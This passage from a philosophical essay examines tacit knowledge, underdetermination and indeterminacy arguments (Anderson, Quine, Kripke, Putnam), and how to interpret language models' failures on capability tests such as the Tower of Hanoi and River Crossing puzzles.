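Evans called the states behind a speaker's understanding tacit knowledge, but he denied that they were beliefs. Wright retells Evans's example of a rat that once fell ill after eating something and now avoids it. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it too, but she may instead keep it away from her family or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else she wants and believes. The rat can only avoid the food. The state that links *a* to John resembles the rat's because it only ever helps the speaker understand sentences that contain *a*. Wright suspects that this argument is decisive against the idea that speakers believe the axioms.

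Johnson and Lepore report a similar argument by Stephen Stich. Suppose that a speaker's grammar includes a certain rule, and a rich linguist promises her a million dollars if English has this rule. If she believed that English has the rule, she would expect the money. She doesn't expect it, because the state that makes her speech conform to the rule has no connection with the rest of her reasoning.

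Wright also doubts that causal structure gives us any reason to describe the states in terms of meaning. We could keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and add that the same state is at work whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing *a*. This would account for the patterns of learning and loss without assuming that anyone knows what *a* stands for. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Alexander Miller's reply that a theory which has to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention. This reply justifies calling it a theory of meaning, but tells us little about what the speaker knows.

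A better reply uses interventions. Suppose we could replace the speaker's state for *a* with a copy of her state for *b*. The word theory predicts that she would then take all ten sentences with *a* to be about Harry. Wright's longer list predicts only that her understanding of those ten sentences would change in some way. To predict how it would change, we would have to add whom each state stands for, and the list would then include the axioms for the names after all.

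This reply establishes that the states carry information about John and Harry and that the speaker uses it. That does not make the states knowledge in the ordinary sense, and *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that they are not knowledge of any kind, because they have no connection with reasons or justification. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, shows that Davies's conditions are easy to meet. She imagines someone who carries a spare heart inside her and unknowingly experiments on it to predict how other people's hearts will respond to three flights of stairs. The size of the heart affects one group of predictions and the resilience of its muscle affects another, just as separate axioms would. By Davies's conditions, this person has a tacit theory of the heart simply because she has a spare heart to experiment on.

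Wright's own proposal avoids the word "knowledge". To understand how a pigeon finds its way home, we could write a program that computes which way the bird should fly, given what it can sense, and then find out how the bird embodies that program. We need not suppose that the pigeon believes any of it. Wright admitted that it was unclear what "embodying" information means, and he saw no reason why each axiom should correspond to a single physical state. Causal abstraction offers one answer, that a system embodies a program if interventions on the system have the results that the program predicts. A single variable of the program may correspond to a pattern spread over many units.

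A speaker's grammar may never need to serve more than one purpose, but beliefs about Prince's family should serve many. If an edit changes a model's answers about Prince Roger Nelson but not about the same man described as the founder of Paisley Park Records, it has produced something closer to the rat's aversion than to a belief. The facts the model learned in training may be better connected, but we would have to test them separately to find out.

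## The view that the evidence cannot single out one answer

Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that Alpaca matched one procedure better than another, but they could test only procedures that someone had thought of, and the number of other possible procedures is unlimited. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that evidence about an opaque system can never single out one account of it. That conclusion can mean three different things.

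Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example of Owen Flanagan's that separates two of them. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when someone types in those numbers. It may simply repeat each number n, or it may calculate

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

Suppose a machine returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when given those numbers. It might be returning the number it is given, n, or it might be computing (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, since the product is zero for all five inputs. Typing in 6 tells these hypotheses apart, because the first predicts 6 and the second 126. If the answer is 126, the last step could still be either "+ n" or "+ (2n − n)", and no input can show which, because 2n − n always equals n. An engineer who watched the circuits could still find out whether the machine doubles the number and subtracts. The most radical claim is that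 even the engineer might be unable to tell, because all the physical facts could fit several accounts of what the machine computes.

When evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses, philosophers say that it underdetermines the choice between them. One of the hypotheses may still be right. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact makes any of them right.

### What outside testing can reveal

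In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked how much we can learn about a machine by pressing its buttons and noting its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the button pressed together determine the next state.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine if the examiner knows nothing about its size. Suppose a box has one button and a lamp, and presses alternately turn the lamp on and off. A two-state machine would do this. But after 100 presses, the examiner cannot rule out a larger machine that counts presses and keeps the lamp on permanently from the 101st.

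If we know a limit on the number of states in a box, a finite number of tests can settle how it will behave. Two boxes with at most n states each will always agree if they agree on the first 2n − 1 readings of the lamp for every sequence of presses. For ten states that means 19 readings, one before the first press and one after each of the next 18. With two buttons, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to make 18 presses, and the examiner has to restart the box for each of them, but the results then determine all its future behaviour. A program is easy to restart. If a machine cannot be restarted, an early press may make some states permanently unreachable, so Moore's results for a single long experiment assume that every state can be reached from every other.

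A finite search can still be too long to finish. Moore compared one kind of difficult machine to a combination lock. A lock that opens after the right six digits needs only about seven states, but the examiner may have to try a million combinations before it opens. A memory made of 100 switches has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to test exhaustively.

Even a complete record of behaviour determines only the smallest machine that would behave that way, and the real one may contain more. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) describes two machines that answer zero to every input. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the input is a prime number. No input could reveal that the second machine can identify primes, but an examiner could find out by connecting a display to its inner state just before the last step.

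Flanagan thought we should accept all such equivalent descriptions as explanations of what a computer does. Buller disagrees, because the descriptions make incompatible claims about the states between input and output. For example, a machine that calculates 2n − n passes through 2n, unlike one that just adds n.

### Anderson's recipe for a mimic

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s when they disputed the nature of mental images. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard had shown people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer when the tilt was greater, as if they were mentally turning a picture until it was upright. Some psychologists inferred that the mind stores visual information in a picture-like form. Others, including John Anderson, had argued that it stores both visual and verbal information as propositions, abstract statements that can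 be true or false. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) concluded that behaviour alone could never settle the dispute.

He divided every theory of this kind into three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an inner state. Transformation, T, turns one inner state into another, and decoding, D, turns an inner state into a response. The whole sequence is DTE, where the operation on the right comes first. Now take a recoding f that gives every inner state its own counterpart in a different format, so that its inverse, f⁻¹, can always recover the original. A rival theory can then use these processes:

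E* = fE

T* = fTf⁻¹

D* = Df⁻¹

The rival encodes the stimulus and puts the result into the new format. To transform a state, it converts it back, applies the old transformation and converts the result again. To respond, it converts the state back and decodes it as before. Its whole sequence is

D*T*E* = (Df⁻¹)(fTf⁻¹)(fE) = D(f⁻¹f)T(f⁻¹f)E = DTE

Each f⁻¹f converts a state to the new format and back, so it changes nothing and we can remove it. The same cancellation works for several transformations in a row, since (fTf⁻¹)(fTf⁻¹) = fTTf⁻¹. The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus. This works only if f keeps every distinction that the original theory makes, so a description that left out colours could not mimic a coloured picture.

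Anderson applied the recipe to tilted letters. In his picture-like theory, the inner state is a grid of ones and zeros that records which squares the letter fills. T rotates the grid by a small angle. Once the letter is upright, D compares it with a stored letter and answers yes if the match is close enough. In the sentence-like theory, the inner state is a list of propositions. For an R, they state that it consists of six line segments and give the segments' lengths, the angles at which they meet, and the positions of the main points relative to the letter's axis. The function f converts the grid into this list, and f⁻¹ reconstructs the grid from it.

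A system that carried out fTf⁻¹ literally would redraw the letter at every step. A much simpler process has the same result, because turning the letter changes only a few angles in the description, and the system can change those directly. If the letter is tilted by 60 degrees and each step turns it by 10, the turn takes six steps under both theories. If a step takes equally long under both, they predict the same reaction time.

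Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that if the mind stores images as descriptions, it has no reason to turn them gradually. It could turn a described letter upside down by exchanging left with right and top with bottom, which should be easier than turning it by 45 degrees, yet people take longer to turn it upside down. Anderson replied that the mind has no reason to turn pictures gradually either, since a computer can turn a grid by 180 degrees in one operation as easily as by one degree. Supporters of both theories must also assume that the mind takes small steps, so the reaction times support a format combined with a process, not the format alone.

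### Can timing and errors expose the mimic?

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that Anderson's theorem supported Anderson's conclusion. He disputed the assumption, among others, that an invertible function connects the states of the rival theories, and argued that different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance. The objection is strongest when two formats lose different information. For example, a coarse grid blurs small details all over the letter, while a short description may give the exact length of one stroke and omit another. No function f can then recover all the information in either format from the other.

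Even where f exists, a system needs time to compute it. Suppose turning the grid one step takes 20 milliseconds, and describing it and redrawing it take 50 each. A system that followed fTf⁻¹ literally would need 120 milliseconds for each step, so a letter tilted by six steps would take 720 milliseconds instead of 120. Anderson answered that we can assume the mimic works faster, since we know too little about the brain to rule this out. He added that a simpler process usually makes the assumption unnecessary, as it does for letters.

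In *Computation and cognition*, Pylyshyn objects to theories that theorists can adjust freely. He separates the mind's fixed capacities, or functional architecture, from the representations and algorithms it uses on particular occasions, and demands independent evidence for each. For example, if other tasks indicated that people need 50 milliseconds to describe a simple picture, theorists could not assume that people need only five milliseconds to do so when judging letters.

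Timing can also distinguish theories that explain reaction times from those that only fit them. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, compares a theory that uses an equation to predict reaction times with one in which the times reflect the number of operations. Psychologists would prefer the second even if both fitted every measurement. This preference counts against a mimic with an added equation for the times, but not against the sentence-like theory of letters, which takes one step for every step of its rival.

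Anderson reports Pylyshyn's observation that when people forget part of an image, they tend to lose a meaningful part of it. This error seems to fit a list better than a photograph, since a damaged list loses an item and a torn photograph loses a corner, but it is also compatible with a picture-like theory that Anderson had sketched. In that theory, the mind stores a scene as many small, overlapping pictures of its meaningful parts, so it could also forget one part at a time. Timing and errors can therefore decide between two definite models, but they are much less likely to decide between "pictures" and "propositions" while supporters of each can keep revising their models.

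It is also unclear how far the two theories of letters disagree. Buller calls two procedures strongly equivalent if their intermediate states correspond one to one and occur in the same order. By this definition Anderson's two theories are strongly equivalent, because f supplies the correspondence. Anderson accepted that the distinction between them then becomes almost meaningless. Pylyshyn's stricter standard for some theories requires their separate symbols to correspond to separate properties of the system. By that standard, the sentence-like theory would be right only if something in the mind corresponded to each proposition about the R.

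### Efficiency and physiology

Anderson limited his claim to behavioural evidence, and he discussed other evidence that might narrow the choice. Well-designed systems tend to have special formats for the information they handle most. The original version of the programming language LISP had only lists. Its successor INTERLISP added arrays, which suit pictures, and strings, which suit sequences of words. A picture could still be stored as a list, but processing it would be much less efficient. Anderson found it plausible that people likewise have separate formats for visual, verbal and abstract information. But a single format for everything seemed simpler to him, so efficiency and simplicity supported different answers. He thought these considerations might eventually show how many formats there are, but not what the formats are like.

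Buller is cautious about such arguments because we cannot assume that the brain uses the most efficient procedure. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw up to six digits and then had to decide whether a certain digit had been among them. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference, so they seemed to search the whole list even after finding the digit. If the brain is inefficient in such a simple task, it may also be inefficient in harder ones.

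Anderson also made an exception for decisive physiological data. He thought that if someone found a grid of activity in a person's brain that matched the object the person was imagining, it would be unreasonable to deny that the brain used a grid. Neuroscientists had no such data in 1978. They had evidence that the right hemisphere is better at spatial tasks, but that hemisphere could be storing propositions about visual matters.

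Researchers can record and alter everything inside a neural network, which gives them a kind of evidence that Anderson's proof does not cover. His f matches whole states with whole states, but not necessarily their parts. In the picture-like theory, clearing a few squares removes the lower right leg of the R. In the sentence-like theory, removing the leg means changing a proposition about which segments the letter has, and others about lengths and angles. Interventions on single parts can therefore separate theories that make the same predictions about behaviour, as Evans argued for grammar. In real networks, though, several mechanisms are sometimes consistent with the results of the same interventions.

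### Quine's rabbit

Quine argued that translation would remain unsettled even if we knew all the physical facts. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word might instead apply to undetached rabbit parts, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages, so the speaker would use the word on the same occasions whichever it meant.

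The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Since an ear is not a foot, a yes would rule out "rabbit part" only if the speaker understood the question as the linguist meant it. The linguist has to ask it in the speaker's language, where the expression translated as "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same animal as". Changing the translation of one expression compensates for changing the translation of the other, much as f⁻¹ in Anderson's decoding compensates for f in his encoding.

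Several hypotheses can fit the same behaviour, just as several physical theories may fit all possible observations. In "On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation" (1970), Quine argued that translation is worse off than physics, because even if we chose one of these physical theories and accepted everything it implied about the world, including speakers' brains, we could still translate the speakers' sentences in incompatible ways. He concluded that no fact makes one of the translations right.

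Any sensible linguist will choose "rabbit" because it is simpler. Quine agreed with the choice but thought it reflected the linguist's own habits and revealed nothing further about the speakers. David Lewis offered a stronger reply in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). On his view, some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them really resemble one another. Being made of gold, for example, is more natural than being either made of gold or owned by a dentist. Lewis held that words and thoughts are about the most natural things that fit people's behaviour well enough, and that this naturalness is part of what makes them about those things. If he is right, simplicity can help the linguist find out what the speakers mean. But his view requires us to accept facts about naturalness that no further observation of the speaker could confirm.

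Quine's argument affects only some questions about the speaker. The translations differ over what she is thinking about when she says "Gavagai", but on all of them she can recognise rabbits and will say the word when she does.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raises a similar doubt about a single person doing sums. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which works like this:

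x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Everything you have calculated so far fits both functions. If you meant quus, the answer that agrees with your past use of the word is 5.

As a hypothesis about what a system will do, the quus rule poses no worse a problem than the choice between 6 and 126. The two adding devices accept 10,000 pairs of numbers, and in 57 × 57 = 3,249 of those pairs both numbers are below 57. If an examiner has tried only those pairs, one more question could expose a device that follows the quus rule. Looking inside the device would also help, because it needs some part that reacts to numbers of 57 or more.

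Kripke's sceptic asks what makes 125 the answer you *should* give if you are to go on using "plus" as you meant it. It doesn't help to say that you were following an instruction, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus". Kripke has two objections to the reply that you meant addition because you are disposed to answer 125. First, some numbers are so long that you would die before adding them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who keeps forgetting to carry will answer 75 to 47 + 38, and we say that he is adding badly, not that he has correctly worked out some other function. Appealing to what he would answer if he made no mistakes requires us to know already which of his answers are mistakes.

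Kripke argues that simplicity does not answer the sceptic, because it can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact but cannot supply the fact itself. Lewis's proposal does better, because it makes naturalness part of what determines meaning, and addition is much more natural than quus. But even if Lewis is right about meaning, we should not expect every system to work in a natural way. Shintani's network, for example, almost always failed when given extra zeros, so it had learned something at least as strange as quus.

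The question about mistakes also arises for machines. If a fault keeps the carrying device's register at 0, the device displays 75 for 47 + 38. We could call it a faulty adding machine or a perfect machine for adding without carrying, and both descriptions fit everything that happens inside it. We can ask the designer of a manufactured device which was intended. If the system is a network, we can look at what its training rewarded, but the sceptic will answer that any finite set of training problems also fits countless functions like quus.

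### Does a rock carry out every calculation?

Hilary Putnam's argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) threatens internal evidence more directly. It concerns finite automata, machines defined by a list of states and rules for moving between them. If a physical system runs a certain automaton, its physical states should follow one another in the same order as the automaton's states. Putnam claimed that every ordinary object meets this condition for every automaton that takes no input.

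Chalmers goes through Putnam's example, in which a rock is matched to an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's surroundings affect it all the time, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can define state a as being in any of the conditions the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and state b as being in any of those from the other three. The rock then goes through abababa, just as the automaton goes through ABABABA. With other groupings, we could say that the rock adds 7 and 8 in the first minute, stores a carry in the next, and ends by reaching 85. If such a grouping were all it took to carry, we would learn nothing about a network by finding that it carries.

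Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. To implement an automaton, a system must go from state a to b whenever it is in a, even if a breeze has cooled it slightly. It must also have the right transitions for states that never occur on this run. If the automaton has a rule leading from C to D, the rock must have a state that would lead to the counterpart of D if the rock were ever in it. Putnam's construction does not provide for this. Chalmers does not object that a and b are unnatural, gerrymandered states, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule them out.

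Chalmers then shows that these requirements are easier to meet than they seem. Suppose an object contains a clock, which runs through its states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays where somebody sets it. The actual run uses one dial setting, so we can match the sequences of states under the other settings to the automaton states that the run never reaches. An object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without input. Chalmers takes this to show that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, since each can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

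When a system takes inputs, the same state can lead to different next states, and the system must reach the right one for every input it could have received. Putnam recognised that a rock does not meet this condition, so he argued more narrowly that any system with the right relations between input and output implements every automaton that has those relations. If so, implementing an automaton would require only the right input-output behaviour. Chalmers replies that Putnam has again matched only one run, but Chalmers also finds a way around this problem. If the table device has a dial and a strip of paper that records every key pressed, we can label each possible record with the state that the carrying device would have reached after the same keys. Under these labels, the table device passes through the right states whatever the input, so it counts as running the carrying device's program.

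To close this loophole, Chalmers requires the states to have parts. The carrying device has one place for the carry and others for the digits. Each place must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies in every combination of their states, including combinations that never occur. This is in effect a test by intervention, in which we change the carry to 0 and leave everything else as it was. The paper strip fails the test because it has no region that stands for the carry alone.

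Some fakes still meet this requirement, but they are enormous, because every part has to record the previous state of every other part. A system with three parts would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thinks a better definition would exclude these systems too, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition. He also suspects that the demand for separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory. But if we drop that demand and count any pattern across the whole system as a part, the paper strip qualifies again. This matters for neural networks, where a single quantity may be spread over many units. A researcher who allows sufficiently complicated patterns could find almost any program in them.

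In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's result. He argues that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton on a particular run. Chalmers had already accepted something close to this, and the dispute is about whether the sequence is enough. Someone might think it is enough for consciousness, since it seems odd that an experience would depend on connections that play no part while it lasts. This puzzle doesn't arise for capacities, because the claim that a device can add is about what it would do with other numbers. A sequence of states that happens to match one sum is therefore no evidence that the device can add.

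### Which claims threaten tests of capacities

Limited data is a problem in physics as well as in tests of opaque systems. Every observation of a dropped stone fits the law of gravity, but it also fits a law under which stones will start to float next year. Physicists accept the law of gravity without waiting to refute the alternative. Examiners likewise need not refute every function like quus, but they do have to test the alternatives they have some reason to expect, such as a shortcut that would have worked in training.

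Behavioural evidence is limited because several hypotheses can fit all possible behaviour, but this mainly affects claims about how a system does something. On both of Anderson's theories, for example, people can recognise tilted letters. He also pointed out that an experiment that refutes a model refutes every other model that predicts the same behaviour, so psychologists can make progress without identifying a unique model. People who think that intelligence or belief depends on inner processes need internal evidence to tell such models apart.

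If Quine and Kripke are right that no fact settles what someone means, this is a bigger problem for tests of belief than for tests of arithmetic. Their arguments also apply to people, so they cannot show that a machine lacks something people have. If no fact settles whether a machine means addition by "plus", the same is true of its examiner. Putnam's argument would make internal evidence worthless if it worked, but there is a better reply to it than to the other two, at least for systems whose parts we can identify and change separately.

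The case of the faulty register is harder to dismiss as a purely philosophical worry. When a system gets a sum wrong, an examiner has to decide whether it can add but made a mistake, or cannot add. The examiner can test part of this question by specifying the conditions. The device cannot add 47 and 38 while its register is stuck, but it can once someone frees the register.

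## What a failed test shows

When a neural network gets a sum wrong, nobody can trace the error to a broken part. The network may be unable to add, or it may have failed because of how the question was worded or a limit on how much it could write.

### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance comes from Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), where competence is a speaker's knowledge of her language. Her performance, how she actually uses it, also depends on her memory and attention. "The mouse the cat bit ran away" is easy to follow. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away" applies the same rule twice, and most people lose track. Chomsky attributed such failures to limited memory, not to ignorance of the rule. People can usually work out who bit whom if they write the sentence down and take their time.

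Critics have used the distinction between competence and performance against language models. Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that they often assume the models capture only patterns of usage and not the competence behind them. But the distinction can also work in a model's favour. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in "Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons" (2020) that we should make the allowances for machines that we already make for children and animals. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the question's wording.

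Firestone's own examples come from image recognition. A network may label a picture "baseball" when people see only meaningless static. The network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and "meaningless static" isn't on the list. When experimenters showed people such pictures with a choice of labels and asked which one a machine had picked, people did better than chance. Part of the apparent difference between how people and the network see these pictures therefore came from the answers each could give.

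### What it takes for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin build the distinction into their definition of a capability. A model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By this they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing that thing, and they don't suppose that the model has a will. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, how the text is split into tokens and how the next token is chosen.

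They propose a test for whether a system is trying. Its output should change when we change something that matters to the task, and stay the same when we change something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 75 to 47 + 38. If it answers 76 to 47 + 39, and 75 again when we ask for "the sum of 47 and 38", it is trying to add, and its wrong answer counts against it. If it replies to every sum that it can't help with arithmetic, its reply doesn't depend on the numbers, and the examiner should discard it. A model that declines 40 sums out of 100 and gets 57 of the other 60 right scores only 57 per cent overall but succeeds in 95 per cent of its attempts, so a system may do badly on a test that it could pass.

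Reliability requires success across a range of questions, because a program that picked tokens at random would eventually produce any correct answer. How much success is enough depends on the task, and a single success at a dangerous task might be worrying. The definition doesn't require success under all conditions, so a model that adds well only when the prompt contains three worked examples can still add. Block's definition of a capacity made a similar allowance for the state a system is in.

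The analysis is harder to apply when errors are systematic. A model that added without carrying would give exactly the answers 75 and 76, and "it is adding without carrying" predicts the model's answers better than "it is trying to add" does. An examiner who insisted on the best explanation would have to discard every sum with a carry as a non-attempt, and the model would then appear to be excellent at adding. Harding and Sharadin's warning against relying on results from a narrow range of attempts helps here, but the examiner still has to decide what the range should have been.

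A model that never tries is also a problem. Harding and Sharadin imagine training that works so well that no prompt can make a model produce hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but we would want to say that training had removed the ability. Similarly, someone with a severe phobia might succeed in picking up a spider if she tried, yet be unable to try. One amendment is to count only actions practically available to the model, meaning that it gives a reasonable probability to some text that would amount to doing them.

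### Obstacles outside the capacity

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that people are often too quick to deny that language models have a capacity, and they describe two biases. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that failing a test of a capacity always indicates that the system lacks it, when something unrelated may have caused the failure. Mechanistic chauvinism is the refusal to credit a model with a capacity, however well it performs, because it works differently from people. For example, the adding networks that Quirke and colleagues studied write their answers from left to right, but their method works for almost any five-digit sum, so it would be chauvinistic to deny that they can add just because of that order.

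Auxiliary oversight is the more important bias for interpreting failures, and Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with several experiments. In one, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models can tell that "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied". They showed models both sentences and asked for a reply of 1 or 2, and they also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. Models often scored better when probabilities were compared. Some models can evidently track grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

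Unequal demands can also distort comparisons with people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, like the one about the mouse. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been given.

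A model may also fail a test because it can't do enough calculation before it answers. Most language models do a limited amount of calculation before each token, so they may fail at a problem with many steps unless they can write the steps down. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat part of its calculation before it writes anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks".

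Sometimes a network has a capacity but fails the test because something else inside it interferes. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. The network developed a general method while it still held answers it had memorised earlier, and these answers worsened its performance on new problems until further training removed them.

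### A rule for excusing failure

If wording, practice, calculation and interference can all hide a capacity, someone determined to defend a claim of competence can explain away any failure, and no test could count against the claim. For example, they might insist that the table device can add 147 and 238 but that long numbers confuse it.

Anyone who blames a failure on an obstacle should name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. We should accept the explanation only if removing the obstacle restores success without supplying the answer. Pencil and paper meet this condition for the sentence about the mouse, because they help readers keep track of the nouns but don't tell them who bit whom. Lampinen's examples meet it too, since a handful of other sentences could hardly teach English grammar to a model that knew none. In Geiping's experiment, the extra repetitions added no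 information about lamps. The defender of the table device can't meet the condition, because no way of presenting 147 + 238 will make the device answer 385. Until someone has removed the supposed obstacle, the excuse is only a hypothesis, and the failure remains evidence against the capacity.

It can be hard to tell whether help supplies the answer. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so we should expect her to believe it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent and found that GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared when they spelled out what the change implied. They attributed the errors to the models' poor grasp of the physical world, not to an inability to represent beliefs.

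But once a prompt states that she can see the popcorn, the model has little left to infer about what she believes. An examiner could test how much the hint reveals by giving the same prompt to a system that certainly lacks the capacity, such as a program that looks for the words "can see" and copies whatever follows them. If that program also passes, the hint supplies most of the answer. A better repair would explain transparent containers in a different story and leave the model to apply the explanation to the bag.

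The rule also shows how to settle a dispute about analogies that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ). Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then put the alphabet in a new order, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. A fair test of this excuse would give the model a tool that reports only the position of each letter, not one that solves analogies, so that the model would still have to work out what had changed and make the same change to the other letters.

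Extra training is a borderline form of help. Harding and Sharadin treat success after extra training as indirect evidence that a model already had the capacity, provided the extra training needed far less computing than the original training.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is also present. The other two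 puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move, and the main models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its written working, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did about as well as the reasoning versions or better. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. By the rule, this excuses some of the ordinary versions' failures, because room for working doesn't supply any of the moves. Beyond a certain size, neither kind solved any puzzles. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less working as the puzzles grew, although they were far from the length limit. Giving them an algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not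 developed problem-solving capabilities that generalise to larger planning problems.

Keller and Eisenmann read the paper as concluding that reasoning models do not think, and object that this treats a capacity as all-or-nothing. The title suggests that reading, but the conclusion about planning is narrower and is compatible with their view that capacities come in degrees, since a model may plan well for 30 moves and badly for 300.

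A more damaging reply was "Comment on The Illusion of Thinking" (2025), whose human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for puzzles with four or more pairs of actors and agents. No sequence of crossings works with that boat when there are six or more pairs, so failing those puzzles is no evidence about any capacity. In "Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking" (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the test with only solvable versions, and reasoning models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

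The reply also attributed failures in Tower of Hanoi to the output limit. This is plausible for the largest puzzles, since fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens a move the list alone would be about five times the limit. Some models wrote that they were cutting the list short for this reason, so by Harding and Sharadin's test they had stopped trying to write it out. But eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let the models solve the puzzle in stages, which should have kept them within the limit, but the models still began to fail at around eight disks.

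According to the reply, models did well on large puzzles when asked for a short program that prints the moves. This request didn't give away the answer, but it changed the task. Many textbooks include programs for Tower of Hanoi, and a model that can write one may still be unable to work through its steps without running it. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that models could know the algorithm and still fail to solve large puzzles.

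A system that rarely slips can still fail at a long procedure. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 0.999, it will complete the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks 77 per cent of the time, with ten disks 36 per cent of the time and with 12 disks only 2 per cent of the time. Its accuracy would seem to collapse although its grasp of the puzzle never changed. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested a remedy in "Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors" (2025). They gave a language model the procedure and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The system solved 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, without an error. This suggests that accumulated slips are a large part of the difficulty. It doesn't show that the model could have discovered a solution, because the prompt contained the procedure.

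One of the original results survives all these objections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11. The reply is right that length is a poor measure of difficulty, since Tower of Hanoi repeats a simple pattern and the small River Crossing puzzle requires some search. But the need for search makes the failure more informative about planning.

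### Does the capacity belong to the model or to the model with its tools?

Meyerson's million moves came from a language model and a program that tracked the disks and counted the votes. The same question of whether to attribute a result to the model or to the program around it arose in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on one test on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

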